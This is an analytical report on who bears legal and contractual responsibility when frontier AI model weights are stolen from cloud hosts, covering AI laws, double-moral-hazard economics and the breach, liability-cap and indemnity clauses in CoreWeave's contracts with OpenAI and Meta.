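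New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required protections for models within the developer's "control," which would have left it unclear whether models on rented machines were covered. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's.

| Law | Who is bound | Duty to protect weights | Deadline for reporting |
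|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Five days for a serious security breach, under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | 15 days, but for stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured |
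| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours for a safety incident |

None of these laws makes a company responsible for a customer's weights just because it hosts them. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters mainly to check who their customers were and to be able to shut down those customers' models.

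### Whether a contract is enough

A developer's contract can require its host to screen technicians, allow inspections and pay for a failure, but it doesn't change whom the law holds responsible. If one of the host's technicians sells the weights, California's attorney general would still have to pursue the developer.

A developer whose weights are stolen from a host may not have broken the law. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its own framework, and theft can happen even when it does. A developer that promised only to use audited hosts, and did so, has probably complied. If it hasn't, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

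SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should discourage a developer from claiming, without checking, that it is highly protected against its hosts' staff. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend that the developer promise audits and certificates instead of a security outcome.

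The European duty is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because the protection itself has to be adequate. A developer would struggle to defend itself by saying that the security weakness was at a cloud provider such as Oracle. Regulators would still have to decide how much a developer can reasonably demand of its provider, and the answer may differ between a company that rents a few servers and one that rents most of a data center campus.

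Reporting depends on the host even more directly, since a developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about. If someone copied Claude's weights out of Amazon Bedrock and AWS took a month to tell Anthropic, the Code's five-day reporting period would start only when Anthropic learned of the theft. Anthropic can ask for faster notice in its contract with Amazon, but none of the three laws requires Amazon to provide it.

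## Why two protectors may each do too little

The law mostly holds the developer responsible for stolen weights, though the host also helps prevent theft. Economists have studied arrangements like this for decades. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss and can't observe that care. A fully insured driver, for example, may park on a riskier street. Double moral hazard arises when two parties produce a result together and neither can verify the other's effort, so each does too little. Product warranties are a standard case, since the owner has less reason to maintain a machine if the manufacturer pays for every breakdown, and the manufacturer has less reason to build it well if the owner pays.

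For model weights, the argument has four premises:

1. Both the developer's and the host's efforts affect the chance of a theft.
2. Neither company can verify how much the other does.
3. The two divide the loss from a theft, so each bears only part of it.
4. Nothing else, such as reputation, makes up the difference.

If all four are true, each company weighs the full cost of a security measure against only its own part of the benefit. Some measures that would be worthwhile for the two together then look too expensive to each, even if both are diligent and honest.

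The theft of more than 100 million customer records from the retailer Target in 2013 illustrates the first premise, because the security vendor's effort did little good without the client's. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the vendor, FireEye, apparently detected the attack and alerted Target, but Target failed to act.

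### Holmstrom's theorem

The basic result comes from the economist Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which studied groups whose members can see what they produce together but not how hard each of them works.

Suppose two partners share their income equally, and an extra hour of work would cost one of them $60 in effort and bring in $100. Together they would gain $40, but the one doing the work would receive only $50 and so would not do it. For both partners to make the right decision every time, each would have to receive the whole of every extra dollar the partnership earns. This is impossible if they divide exactly what they earn, because they would need two dollars for every extra dollar of income.

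A cleverer rule, such as a bonus that disappears if income falls just short of a target, doesn't solve the problem either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes, gives a proof that covers such rules. Suppose income comes in $100 short because one partner slacked off. Nobody knows which one it was, so the rule has to cut both partners' pay by enough to deter either of them. When both are working as hard as they should, slacking off enough to lower income by $100 saves a partner about $100 worth of effort, so each must lose at least that much, or about $200 together. But income has fallen by only $100, and a rule that pays out exactly what comes in can cut their combined pay by only that amount.

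The partners can solve this if they let money leave the partnership. Border gives an example in which every member gets a fixed bonus if the team reaches the ideal output and nothing otherwise. If the team falls short, none of its members may keep what it produced. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) describes the outsider who administers such a scheme, for example a venture capitalist, as a "budget-breaker." Holmstrom concluded that, for this reason, firms in which owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

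The same arithmetic applies when weights are stolen, except that the developer and host share a loss instead of an income. If a theft costs them 1,000 in total, each will take the right amount of care only if it faces a loss of the full 1,000. The host would therefore have to pay 1,000 to someone other than the developer.

Later work found exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that if team members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them after a poor result, can sometimes produce the best effort without an outsider. Two companies seem unlikely to sign such a contract. *Joint Production in Teams* is more relevant because it drops the assumption that the team has a single measure of its output. With two members, a rule that divides everything between them can generally produce the best effort if there are more measures of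 the result than kinds of effort. A developer and a host could measure more than whether a theft occurred, such as how many test intrusions each stopped. But they also make many kinds of effort, from screening guards to patching firmware, so they would need many measures.

### A numerical example

How much each company underspends depends on the numbers. Suppose a theft would cost the developer and host a combined 1,000, and a thief can get in through either company's layer of protection. A layer fails with probability q = 10% if its company spends nothing, and q·e^(−x) if the company spends x. Each unit of spending cuts the remaining risk by about 63%, from 10% to 3.7% with the first unit and to 1.4% with the second.

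A company that bears a loss of B when its layer fails will choose x to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

x + B·q·e^(−x)

Spending another unit is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected loss by more than one unit. This holds until the layer's probability of failure falls to 1/B. If 1/B is higher than q, even the first unit isn't worth spending, so the company spends nothing and its layer's probability of failure stays at q.

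The joint cost in the table is the two companies' spending plus the expected loss from a theft. The probabilities are small enough to add together.

| Who bears the loss | Host's layer fails | Developer's layer fails | Total spending | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company faces the full 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Each bears 500 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Host pays at most 10, developer bears 990 | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | 106 |
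| The same cap, but the host would also lose 500 in other business | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5 | 11.5 |

An even split doubles the risk of a theft, as the theory predicts, but it raises the joint cost by only about 5%, because what the companies save on protection nearly offsets the extra loss they expect. The liability cap raises the joint cost to more than nine times its lowest possible level, because a host that can lose only 10 has no reason to spend anything. The developer can't fix this by spending more on its own layer, because the thief gets in through the host's.

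In the last row, the cap is still 10, but the host expects a theft to drive away other customers, which brings its layer down to about 0.2%. (The joint cost leaves out this lost business because most of it would probably go to other hosts.) A cap is therefore harmful mainly when a host has little else at stake. Owning shares in the developer also adds to the host's B.

These figures omit losses to outsiders. If thieves used the model for cyberattacks that cost outsiders another 9,000, each layer should have a failure probability of 0.01%. A company that owned both the model and the data center, as Google does, would avoid double moral hazard because it would bear all of the private loss. But it would still reduce each layer's failure probability only to 0.1%, because it would not count the victims' losses.

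### Defenses that come in one piece

In the example, a company can buy security in small amounts, and every amount helps. This is roughly true of protection against criminals, who may move on to an easier target, but less true of protection against states. For instance, a room shielded on only three walls still leaks radio signals.

Suppose a state attacker has a good chance of stealing the weights, and a defense costing 200 would cut that chance by 30 percentage points. With 1,000 at stake, the defense reduces the expected loss by 300, so it is worth buying. But if the companies split the loss evenly, it saves each of them only 150, so neither buys it alone. The even split leads them to spend nothing here, whereas in the earlier example it led both to spend a little less than they should.

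The two companies can solve this problem by agreeing on who pays, at least for defenses that both can see. If each pays 100, each comes out ahead by 50. A very uneven split of the loss can also help, because a developer that bears 990 of it would save 297 and would gladly pay the host 200 to build the defense. Such agreements suit walls, shielding and double doors, which the developer can inspect before paying. They work less well for procedures that must continue every night for years, such as keeping two cleared people in the room.

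The number of sites is a harder problem to solve. If five hosts hold the same model, a state attacker can avoid the one with the new defense. All five may have to install it before the risk falls by 30 points, and installing it at all five would cost 1,000 to save 300. The developer would do better to keep its most valuable weights at one site and pay for the defense once.

### Why refunds fail

Economists have applied these ideas to companies that hire a managed security provider, which watches a client's network and runs its firewalls. A cloud provider does a different job, but it also shares security work with a customer who can't see most of what it does.

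The main paper, *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013), models one provider serving at least two client firms, where nobody can observe anybody else's effort. Under the usual contract, the provider pays the client some fraction of the loss if thieves get in. The provider makes the ideal effort only if this refund is 100%, but a client with a full refund has no reason to make any effort. No partial refund gives both of them the full incentive.

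One possible remedy, drawn from Holmstrom's work, is a payment to an outsider. Lee and colleagues found that this also fails, because the provider writes the contract. The provider wants the largest total for itself and its clients, since it can collect much of it in fees. Money that goes to an outsider reduces that total, so the provider won't offer to pay enough. Destroying the money doesn't help either. The provider would again make the ideal effort only if it refunded the whole loss, in which case the client would again do nothing.

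Their solution is a contract among the provider and all its clients. When thieves break into one client's system, the provider pays the other clients. The breached client gets no compensation and in some versions must also pay. In the example above, the provider would pay 1,000 to its other clients and the developer would bear its own loss of 1,000, so both layers would reach 0.1%. The other clients take the place of Holmstrom's outsider, and because they are parties to the contract, the money stays in the group.

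The mathematics is sound, but the contract would be strange for frontier AI. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave each serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI could receive a large payment if someone stole Claude. OpenAI would then have less reason to warn Anthropic about an attack. Anthropic would also have to agree to receive nothing from its host after a disastrous theft. Hui and colleagues surveyed contracts from eight large security providers and found none that worked this way.

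### Liability that depends on effort

Hui and colleagues looked for a contract that needs only two parties. In their model, the provider sets a price and a rate of compensation, and then the provider and client each choose how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. They add one assumption to those of Lee and colleagues, which is that after a breach, someone can find out what the client had done to protect itself.

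This makes two new contracts possible. In one, compensation shrinks in proportion to the client's negligence. A client whose carelessness doubled the risk of a breach would recover half its loss. The other sets a standard of care, and the client recovers its full loss if it met the standard and nothing otherwise. The client then does exactly what the standard requires, since doing more would cost money and gain nothing. The provider expects to pay for any breach in full, so it makes the ideal effort too.

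The simple standard works better than the proportional contract when auditors make mistakes. Hui and colleagues assume that auditors sometimes overlook precautions, for instance because the attacker deleted the logs. The simple standard still works if the errors are modest and the contract sets the threshold slightly lower to allow for them. The proportional contract mostly fails because every error changes the payment.

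They also calculated the effect of an ordinary refund when an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two parties' defenses, as is usual with model weights. With the cost functions they chose, both parties make half the ideal effort and lose half the net benefit of protection.

All of these contracts require the provider to pay the client's full loss. Hui and colleagues show that if liability is capped below that amount, none of the contracts gives both parties the right incentive, although the two that depend on effort still do better than a contract with third parties. Many security providers limit their liability to a year's fees or less. A host is unlikely to agree to cover the full loss from the theft of a frontier model, and it would charge a great deal if it did.

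For model weights, it would make more sense to reverse the roles. The developer already bears most of the loss, so its incentive is close to right, and the contract should check the host's effort instead. It would set a standard for the host, and the host would pay only if it fell short and a theft followed. In the numerical example, meeting the standard costs the host 4.6, and a liability of about 370 would be enough to make it comply. A contract that ignored effort would need a liability of 1,000, but even 370 is far above a cap of 10.

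Penalties for failed inspections could work even under the cap. If the host owes 10 each time inspectors find it below the standard, it will comply as long as they would catch it about half the time, because the expected penalty would exceed the 4.6 it saves by falling short. The penalty can be this small because the host risks it at every inspection, whereas thefts are rare. But the host will concentrate on whatever inspectors check, so the penalties will improve security only to the extent that those checks cover what protects the model.

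### When the attacker chooses the target

The numerical example assumes that an attack hits both layers and doesn't react to them. A capable attacker first finds out which layer is weaker and targets it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes a system whose reliability depends only on the lowest effort anyone makes. Nobody in such a system has a reason to do more than the others, because the extra effort would protect a part that the attacker isn't going to try.

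Two parties with the same costs and the same amount to lose can therefore reach the ideal level of security without a contract. Each bears only half the loss, but each also pays only half the cost of raising the lowest point, so the balance of cost and loss is the same for each as for the two together. Double moral hazard does no harm in that case, though the parties may still settle at a lower level if each expects little of the other. Varian found that they avoid this if one goes first and the other can see what it did, so a developer that shows its host what protections it has installed may get the host to do more.

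The result is much worse when the stakes are unequal, because the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone. A host with a cap of 10 and nothing else at stake would spend nothing, and the developer would then have no reason to protect its own layer against that attacker either. Adding parties also makes the result worse, because it raises the chance that one of them has high costs or little to lose. This is a concern for Anthropic, which has at least five hosts.

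Varian also describes a contest where the attacker decides how hard to try. If security costs the defender little relative to the value of what it protects, the defender spends just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the better ratio of benefit to cost, the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A government that badly wants a frontier model may well have the better ratio, so moderate spending might do very little to stop it.

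*Managing cloud security in the presence of strategic hacker and joint responsibility* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to cloud computing. In the paper, the hacker chooses how hard to attack based on how the provider and customer divide responsibility, which depends on whether the customer rents computers, a platform or finished software. The hacker tries hardest in the middle of that range, and this leads the provider and customer to rely on each other's efforts. CoreWeave's standard clusters may be closer to the middle than their "bare metal" label suggests, because CoreWeave and its customer both have duties in the operating system and the cluster software.

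In that model, ordinary refund contracts can lead both parties to spend too much as well as too little. As alternatives, Wu and colleagues propose that the provider check the customer's effort and adjust compensation accordingly, much as in Hui and colleagues' contracts, or that an outside agency monitor both companies. A developer would probably prefer the outside agency, because the provider's effort is harder to see than the developer's.

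### Spending too much

Protectors can also spend too much. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) models organizations that share information with their neighbors and face an attacker who picks targets strategically. In a large ring, each organization spends more than is best for the group. One likely reason is that some of the spending only diverts the attacker to a neighbor.

The hosts of a single model could also compete on security. Each suffers most if the theft takes place on its own machines, so it has some reason to be harder to break into than the others. The developer loses the same weights wherever the thief gets in, so it benefits only when the weakest host improves. A race among the well-defended hosts would therefore mostly waste money, and a host with little to lose might not take part.

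Developers can overspend too. Hui and colleagues point out that when two defenses do the same job, a client may do too much because it knows a liability cap will make the provider do too little. For example, a developer might build a second system to watch network traffic even though the host could do this more cheaply.

*Cloud Service Model's Role in Provider and User Security Investment Incentives* (Yang, Jacob and Raghunathan, 2021) models the opposite reaction, in which customers with more to lose take more care and a provider with low service costs responds by taking less. As AI models become more valuable, developers will presumably protect them better, and some hosts could respond by doing less. *Economics of Cloud Security* (Jacob, Raghunathan and Yang, 2015) gives a reason to avoid simple rules about who will do what. It found that customers who rent bare computing infrastructure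 don't always make more effort than customers who rent finished software, even though they control more of the system.

### How much effort is really hidden

A developer can verify some of its host's effort through attestation, and can have auditors check the host's screening procedures or how quickly it installs patches. The premise that neither company can verify the other's effort is therefore too strong. Some security technology also makes the host's effort less important. Suppose a host spends nothing on protection and its layer has a 10% chance of failing. If confidential computing cut that chance to 1%, the expected damage from the host's neglect would fall to a tenth. The developer can pay for that improvement and verify much of it without relying on the host's incentives.

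Most of what remains hidden is activity on training clusters and who physically handles the machines. State attackers are likely to look for these weaknesses, so double moral hazard may be a minor problem against criminals but a serious one against states, even at the same host.

The host also sees only part of what the developer does. It can't easily tell, for example, whether the developer lets too many engineers copy checkpoints. This matters less, because the developer has so much to lose from a theft, but it could matter in a dispute, when each company would have only some of the logs and a reason to interpret them in its own favor.

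### Reputation and discovery

The best objection to this argument is that cloud providers have reputations to protect. A hyperscaler sells to thousands of businesses that trust it with their data, so 500 may be far too low an estimate of the business it would lose. A small neocloud has less to lose in total, but it may depend on a few large customers. SpaceX, for example, depends heavily on Anthropic, and the threat of Anthropic leaving could give it a stronger reason to protect Anthropic's models than any damages Anthropic might recover in court.

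Reputation only works as an incentive if people find out about a theft, and even a developer that discovers one may not know which of its hosts was responsible. If there is only a 20% chance that anyone traces a theft to the host, the expected loss of business falls from 500 to 100, and the failure probability of the host's layer rises from about 0.2% to about 1%. Liability is weakened in the same way, because the refund contracts, the contracts with third parties and the contracts that depend on effort all work only if somebody notices the breach.

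The host is often best placed to notice a breach, but it has reasons not to look very hard. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, found that a provider hired both to prevent and to detect breaches has a significant disincentive to put effort into detection. Hiring a second company for detection reduces this problem, but it makes the two jobs harder to coordinate and can leave the client worse off. A developer could still do some detection itself, for example by reviewing every request for an encryption key, and it would have no reason to ignore what it found.

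### What a large customer can bargain for

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest customers their hosts have ever had, but in the theoretical models this gives them less power to demand better security than one would expect. Lee and colleagues found that when clients can bargain, their bargaining power changes only the fixed fee. Even a weak client gets the contract that produces the best effort, because both sides gain from it and can then negotiate how to divide the gain. By the same reasoning, a powerful client can get a discount but not effort that nobody can verify.

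In real negotiations, a developer's size can help it check its host's security. A developer that rents most of a building can ask to station its own staff there, which a customer with fifty servers can't. Apple got Google to accept an independent ledger of hardware, though Apple rents far less capacity than Anthropic. The shortage of computing power weakens developers' bargaining position, because a host that could fill the same machines with another tenant next month, as SpaceX says it could, has little need to accept inspectors.

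All of this is theory, and there is little evidence on whether hosts do less because they bear less of the loss. SemiAnalysis's tests found that many neoclouds patched slowly and isolated customers from one another poorly, as one would expect from companies with small liabilities and modest reputations. But young, fast-growing companies with few security staff would look much the same even if they bore all of the loss. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to check whether a host improved after a customer raised the host's liability or began inspecting it, but the contracts and inspection reports needed for this are almost all private.

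## What the contracts say about a breach

Most contracts between AI developers and their hosts are private. CoreWeave is a partial exception, because US securities law requires listed companies to file their most important contracts, though they can black out terms they consider immaterial and treat as confidential. CoreWeave blacked out the amounts, but the surrounding clauses still show much of how it divides the cost of a breach with its largest customers.

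One of these contracts is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which both chief executives signed in May 2025. It covers bare-metal servers. Fortune reported that OpenAI would pay up to $4 billion through 2029. According to a loan document on Boardroom Alpha, the two companies also have an agreement dated March 7, 2025. That agreement's terms may differ.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023 but is still in use. According to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Signs $14.2B Cloud Capacity Agreement with Meta*, the agreement governs an order of up to $14.2 billion that Meta placed in September 2025. In April 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced about $21 billion of further capacity for Meta through 2032.

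Customers who don't negotiate get a provider's standard terms. Google's standard cloud terms don't apply to customers who signed an offline version (Google, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have almost certainly negotiated their own terms with the large cloud providers, so the standard terms mainly show what a small developer gets and the starting point for a large one's negotiations.

### How a claim works

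If a thief copies a checkpoint from a cloud provider's machine, a developer seeking compensation must first show that the provider broke a promise, such as a security warranty (a commitment to keep certain protections in place). The provider may respond that a force majeure clause excuses it because a war, a flood or another event beyond its control caused the failure.

If that defense fails, the developer can claim only for the kinds of loss the contract covers. Most contracts exclude consequential damages, meaning indirect losses such as lost profits. A liability cap then limits how much the developer can recover for the remaining losses, unless an exception applies, such as one for gross negligence (extreme carelessness). If outsiders sue the developer over the theft, the developer may also be able to rely on an indemnity, which is the host's promise to pay for such claims.

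### What the host promises to secure

In its standard agreement, last updated in June, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content." It provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. The customer has to configure the services properly and protect its own data, possibly with encryption. A customer could sue over unreasonable measures, but the standard is very loose. Google's promise to maintain "technical, organisational and physical measures" is not much more specific.

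OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives it more protection. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own, follow the security standards listed in an exhibit, and at least meet industry standards for similar cloud services, such as SOC 2 and ISO. It warrants that it and its subcontractors will comply for the whole term. OpenAI is "solely responsible" for securing its own environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes a security incident by breaching those standards.

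A host that meets the standards therefore owes little or nothing if a thief gets in anyway. SOC 2 and ISO certificates show that a company has sensible security controls, not that it can stop a foreign intelligence service. If OpenAI wants stricter security, the contract treats this as a request for a new feature, which CoreWeave has to provide unless doing so is "technologically or commercially impracticable." OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. It could use this clause to buy a shielded room, for example, without renegotiating the whole contract.

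Meta's contract with CoreWeave requires safeguards that meet "the standards of industry practice," including encryption of data in storage and in transit. CoreWeave also warrants that it won't "materially decrease the security of the Service." But if CoreWeave breaks that warranty, Meta can only terminate the contract and get a refund. To claim damages, Meta would have to rely on the separate section on security.

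If the thief uses a stolen login, the developer will probably bear the loss under any of these contracts. OpenAI is responsible for all activity in its environment, and Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts* finds the same wording in three agreements that CoreWeave filed. AWS's terms are similar, and both AWS and CoreWeave make an exception if their own breach of contract lets the thief in.

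### Whether weights count as protected data

None of these contracts mentions model weights, but their definitions of customer data are broad enough to include them. OpenAI's definition covers "information, documents, images, files or materials" that anyone uploads, creates, changes or stores in its environment, which includes checkpoints created there. AWS's definition of customer content includes "computational results," which fits weights trained on its machines.

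Whether weights are also confidential information can matter much more, because OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave sets a separate liability cap for a breach of the security standards but no cap for a breach of confidentiality. Confidential information includes anything a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, and OpenAI's weights obviously qualify under that definition. CoreWeave might object that OpenAI only stored the weights on its machines and never "disclosed" them to it. That objection looks weak, because another clause mentions unauthorized disclosure of customer data caused by CoreWeave's breach of the confidentiality section.

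A single theft could breach both the confidentiality terms and the security standards. CoreWeave has to protect OpenAI's confidential information as carefully as its own most important secrets. If it leaves a known flaw unfixed and a thief uses it to steal a checkpoint, OpenAI will call this a breach of confidentiality, while CoreWeave will call it a breach of the security standards. The published text doesn't settle which classification applies, and billions of dollars could depend on the answer.

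Meta's contract with CoreWeave names customer data as confidential information, but provides that a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute a breach" of the confidentiality section. Almost any theft from CoreWeave's machines would seem to fall under the security section first, so the confidentiality of Meta's weights probably doesn't help Meta escape the liability cap. Microsoft's standard customer agreement has similarly lifted its liability limits for breaches of confidentiality but kept them for customer data. AWS's confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information.

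A small CoreWeave customer may have less protection even where the contract uses the same words. CoreWeave's standard *Data Processing Agreement* defines "Processed Customer Data" as personal data uploaded to its services. Model weights mostly aren't personal data, so the agreement's duties would rarely apply to them.

The bribed technician who copies a checkpoint is a difficult case even under OpenAI's contract. CoreWeave must not permit its staff to copy OpenAI's data or pass it to others. OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave's own employee disclosed its secrets, so no cap applies. CoreWeave could reply that it screened the technician properly and never permitted the copying. The caps also don't apply to "willful misconduct" by either company or a subcontractor, but that exception doesn't mention individual employees. A court would have to decide whether to attribute the technician's crime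 to CoreWeave.

### Which losses the host pays for

AWS's terms exclude lost profits, revenues, customers, opportunities and goodwill, as well as "the value of your content." That list covers nearly everything a developer loses when someone steals its weights, because its own copy still works and it has nothing to repair or replace. Excluding the value of content also rules out one of the better arguments a developer might have made, that the theft directly reduced the value of the file. Google's standard terms exclude lost revenues and profits too.

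OpenAI's contract excludes damages for lost revenues and indirect losses, except after gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. It counts some losses as direct, including government fines, the cost of notifying people and up to a year of credit monitoring. These are the usual costs of losing personal data, and the theft of a model checkpoint would not create a need for credit monitoring. The list also includes damages from the disclosure of OpenAI's data through a breach of confidentiality. Those could be worth far more than the rest combined, but to recover them OpenAI would have to win the argument over how the contract labels model weights.

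Meta's contract excludes damages for lost profits, revenue and goodwill. It lifts the cap on liability for breaches of confidentiality and for indemnities. The next sentence is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta can ever recover lost profits.

The published text of Meta's contract has no exception for gross negligence. Meta may not need one, because New York law governs both CoreWeave contracts, and New York courts generally refuse to enforce a liability cap after gross negligence. However, those courts look for conduct close to intentional wrongdoing. AWS removes its liability limits for gross negligence only for customers in the European Union and, more narrowly, in Japan. For other customers, it refers to whatever limits the law imposes. AWS revised that wording in September 2025, according to its *Recent Changes* (2026).

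AWS defines gross negligence only in an indemnity clause for Australian consumers and small businesses. The definition requires "a wilful and significant disregard of an obvious and material risk" by an employee with authority to bind AWS. An engineer forgetting a patch or a technician taking a bribe wouldn't meet that definition, but a senior manager knowingly leaving a serious flaw open might.

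| | AWS standard terms | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security promise | Reasonable measures | Listed standards, and at least industry standards | Listed standards and industry practice |
| Weights as customer data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights as confidential information | No | Probably | Yes, but a security breach isn't a confidentiality breach |
| General cap | 12 months' fees | Blacked out | Blacked out |
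| Cap for security breaches | The same | Separate, blacked out | Separate, blacked out |
| Lost profits or revenues | Excluded | Revenues excluded, with exceptions | Excluded; any exception is blacked out |
| Gross negligence | No limits for EU customers | No limits | No exception in the published text |

### When outsiders sue

If thieves use a stolen model for a cyberattack, the victims may sue the developer. AWS's standard indemnity covers only claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property, and customers must protect AWS against claims about their use of the services. CoreWeave's indemnity for Meta also does not cover security breaches.

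OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is broader, requiring CoreWeave to pay for outsiders' claims to the extent that its breach of the security standards caused the incident. If OpenAI also broke its own security duties, each company pays in proportion to its fault, which a court decides or the two agree on. This resembles the proportional contract that Hui and colleagues analyzed and is just as vulnerable to missing evidence, though it covers outsiders' claims rather than the customer's own loss.

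CoreWeave accepted still more liability in a third agreement, where it must cover outsiders' claims over any security incident "except to the extent caused by an act or omission of Customer." If CoreWeave met every standard and a very capable thief still got in, it would have to pay those claims, provided the customer hadn't contributed. OpenAI's clause on security incidents wouldn't help OpenAI in that situation.

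The unnamed customer in the clause is probably Microsoft. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* lists one master services agreement among the documents that CoreWeave filed on March 3, 2025. OpenAI hadn't yet signed with CoreWeave by then, and Meta's indemnity is different. Microsoft was one of CoreWeave's top two customers in 2024, according to Fortune, so it had plenty of bargaining power. The clause covers only claims by outsiders, not the customer's own losses.

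### Whether an attack by a state excuses the host

The force majeure clauses differ in whom they protect and which events they cover. The AWS clause protects both sides against any cause beyond their reasonable control, including "acts or orders of government, acts of terrorism, or war." The Meta clause protects only CoreWeave, and its examples include "acts of government," "acts of terror" and "denial of service attacks," which overwhelm a system with traffic. The OpenAI clause protects both companies and includes an "act of war," but the event must be unforeseeable, impossible to get around by reasonable means, and not due to the company's own negligence.

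None of the three mentions theft by a foreign intelligence service. CoreWeave could at least try to argue against Meta that such a theft falls under "acts of government", since a government commits it, though lawyers usually take the phrase to mean things like bans and seizures. It would have a weaker case against OpenAI, because governments often spy on companies without anyone calling it war, and a company that hosts frontier models can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable when its own customers publish policies about it.

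The host may not need to invoke force majeure. If it followed the agreed standards and a state still got in, it can argue that it did not breach the contract. The more capable the attacker, the easier it is for the host to show that ordinary industry security would not have stopped the attack. A developer with a contract like OpenAI's would therefore bear most of the loss from a sophisticated attack by a state, and would have its best chance of compensation if the host should have stopped the attack easily.

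A developer could change this by writing a stricter standard into the contract, such as RAND's SL4 or the SL5 Task Force's draft. OpenAI may have done so in the security exhibit, which isn't public.

### Notice, testing and termination

OpenAI has to use commercially reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave about a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. CoreWeave has to tell OpenAI "without undue delay," and the words that follow, which may set a deadline, are blacked out. CoreWeave must also preserve the records, help OpenAI investigate and work with OpenAI on how to prevent a repeat. The duty extends to intrusions at a subcontractor's facilities that are associated with OpenAI's confidential information. AWS's standard agreement sets no deadline for telling customers about a breach.

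Meta's contract requires CoreWeave to give notice "immediately," and the outer time limit is blacked out. It also forbids CoreWeave to tell any third party about the incident without Meta's approval, unless data-protection rules require it. Third parties presumably include CoreWeave's other customers, so in principle Meta could stop CoreWeave from warning OpenAI about an intruder who had attacked both companies. The data-protection exception might not apply to a theft of weights, because the theft might not involve any personal data.

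The main text of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave doesn't give OpenAI a right to inspect CoreWeave's buildings, though the security exhibit might. OpenAI can ask for information about the standards and can test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them. It has to give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential, and CoreWeave isn't responsible for any downtime the tests cause. The right to test is valuable, but it covers only equipment and software, not CoreWeave's staff.

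Either company can terminate CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI if the other commits a material breach and doesn't cure it in time. It isn't obvious what would count as a cure after model weights are stolen. CoreWeave could fix the vulnerability and claim that it had cured the breach, while OpenAI could point out that the thief still had the weights. If OpenAI terminated the contract, it would also need replacement computing capacity. CoreWeave must continue the service for a transition period after termination, but its length is redacted.

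Meta would get back the unused part of any prepaid fees if it terminated for cause. Customers on AWS's standard terms can leave at any time, and AWS can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. A developer that has promised to spend tens of billions of dollars needs different terms, since the right to close its account helps little if it must still make the minimum payments.

### What CoreWeave blacked out

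The missing parts include most of what an outsider would need to calculate a payment:

- In both contracts: the general cap, the separate cap for security breaches, the notice period before a company can terminate for breach, and the outsiders' claims that the customer must cover.
- In OpenAI's contract: some words about how fast CoreWeave must report an incident, the names of the approved subcontractors, the length of the transition period, and part of the clause on ownership.
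- In Meta's contract: the deadline for reporting an incident and the sentence after the exceptions to the cap.

CoreWeave's filings name the exhibits that contain the security standards but don't include their text. This is a serious gap for OpenAI's contract, because nearly everything CoreWeave owes after a theft depends on whether it met those standards. Both contracts give priority to the order forms, so an order could change any of the terms described here. Separate caps for security breaches are usually higher than general ones, but the public can't check whether these are.

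### A cap of twelve months' fees

AWS's standard terms cap liability at what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. Google's standard terms also generally set the cap at 12 months' fees, as do Microsoft's for subscriptions. The cap is small for most customers, but it can be very large for frontier developers because they spend so much on cloud services.

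In a hypothetical contract worth $1.25 billion a month, the price that Anthropic first agreed with SpaceX, a cap of twelve months' fees would be $15 billion. In this example, a theft costs the developer $300 million in direct expenses, such as investigating the breach and moving to other machines, and $20 billion in lost profits. In a second hypothetical contract, a small developer pays $50,000 a month, so a twelve-month cap would be $600,000. A theft costs it $2 million in direct expenses and $30 million in lost profits. The table is for cases where the host is clearly at fault and no exception applies.

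| Terms of the contract | Large developer recovers | Small developer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, lost profits included | $20.3 billion | $32 million |
| Cap only | $15 billion | $600,000 |
| Exclusion of lost profits only | $300 million | $2 million |
| Both | $300 million | $600,000 |

The large developer would gain nothing by doubling its cap, because its direct losses are far below it, but it would recover $14.7 billion more if lost profits were included. Including lost profits would not help the small developer while its cap stayed at $600,000, and it would recover less than 2% of its loss either way.

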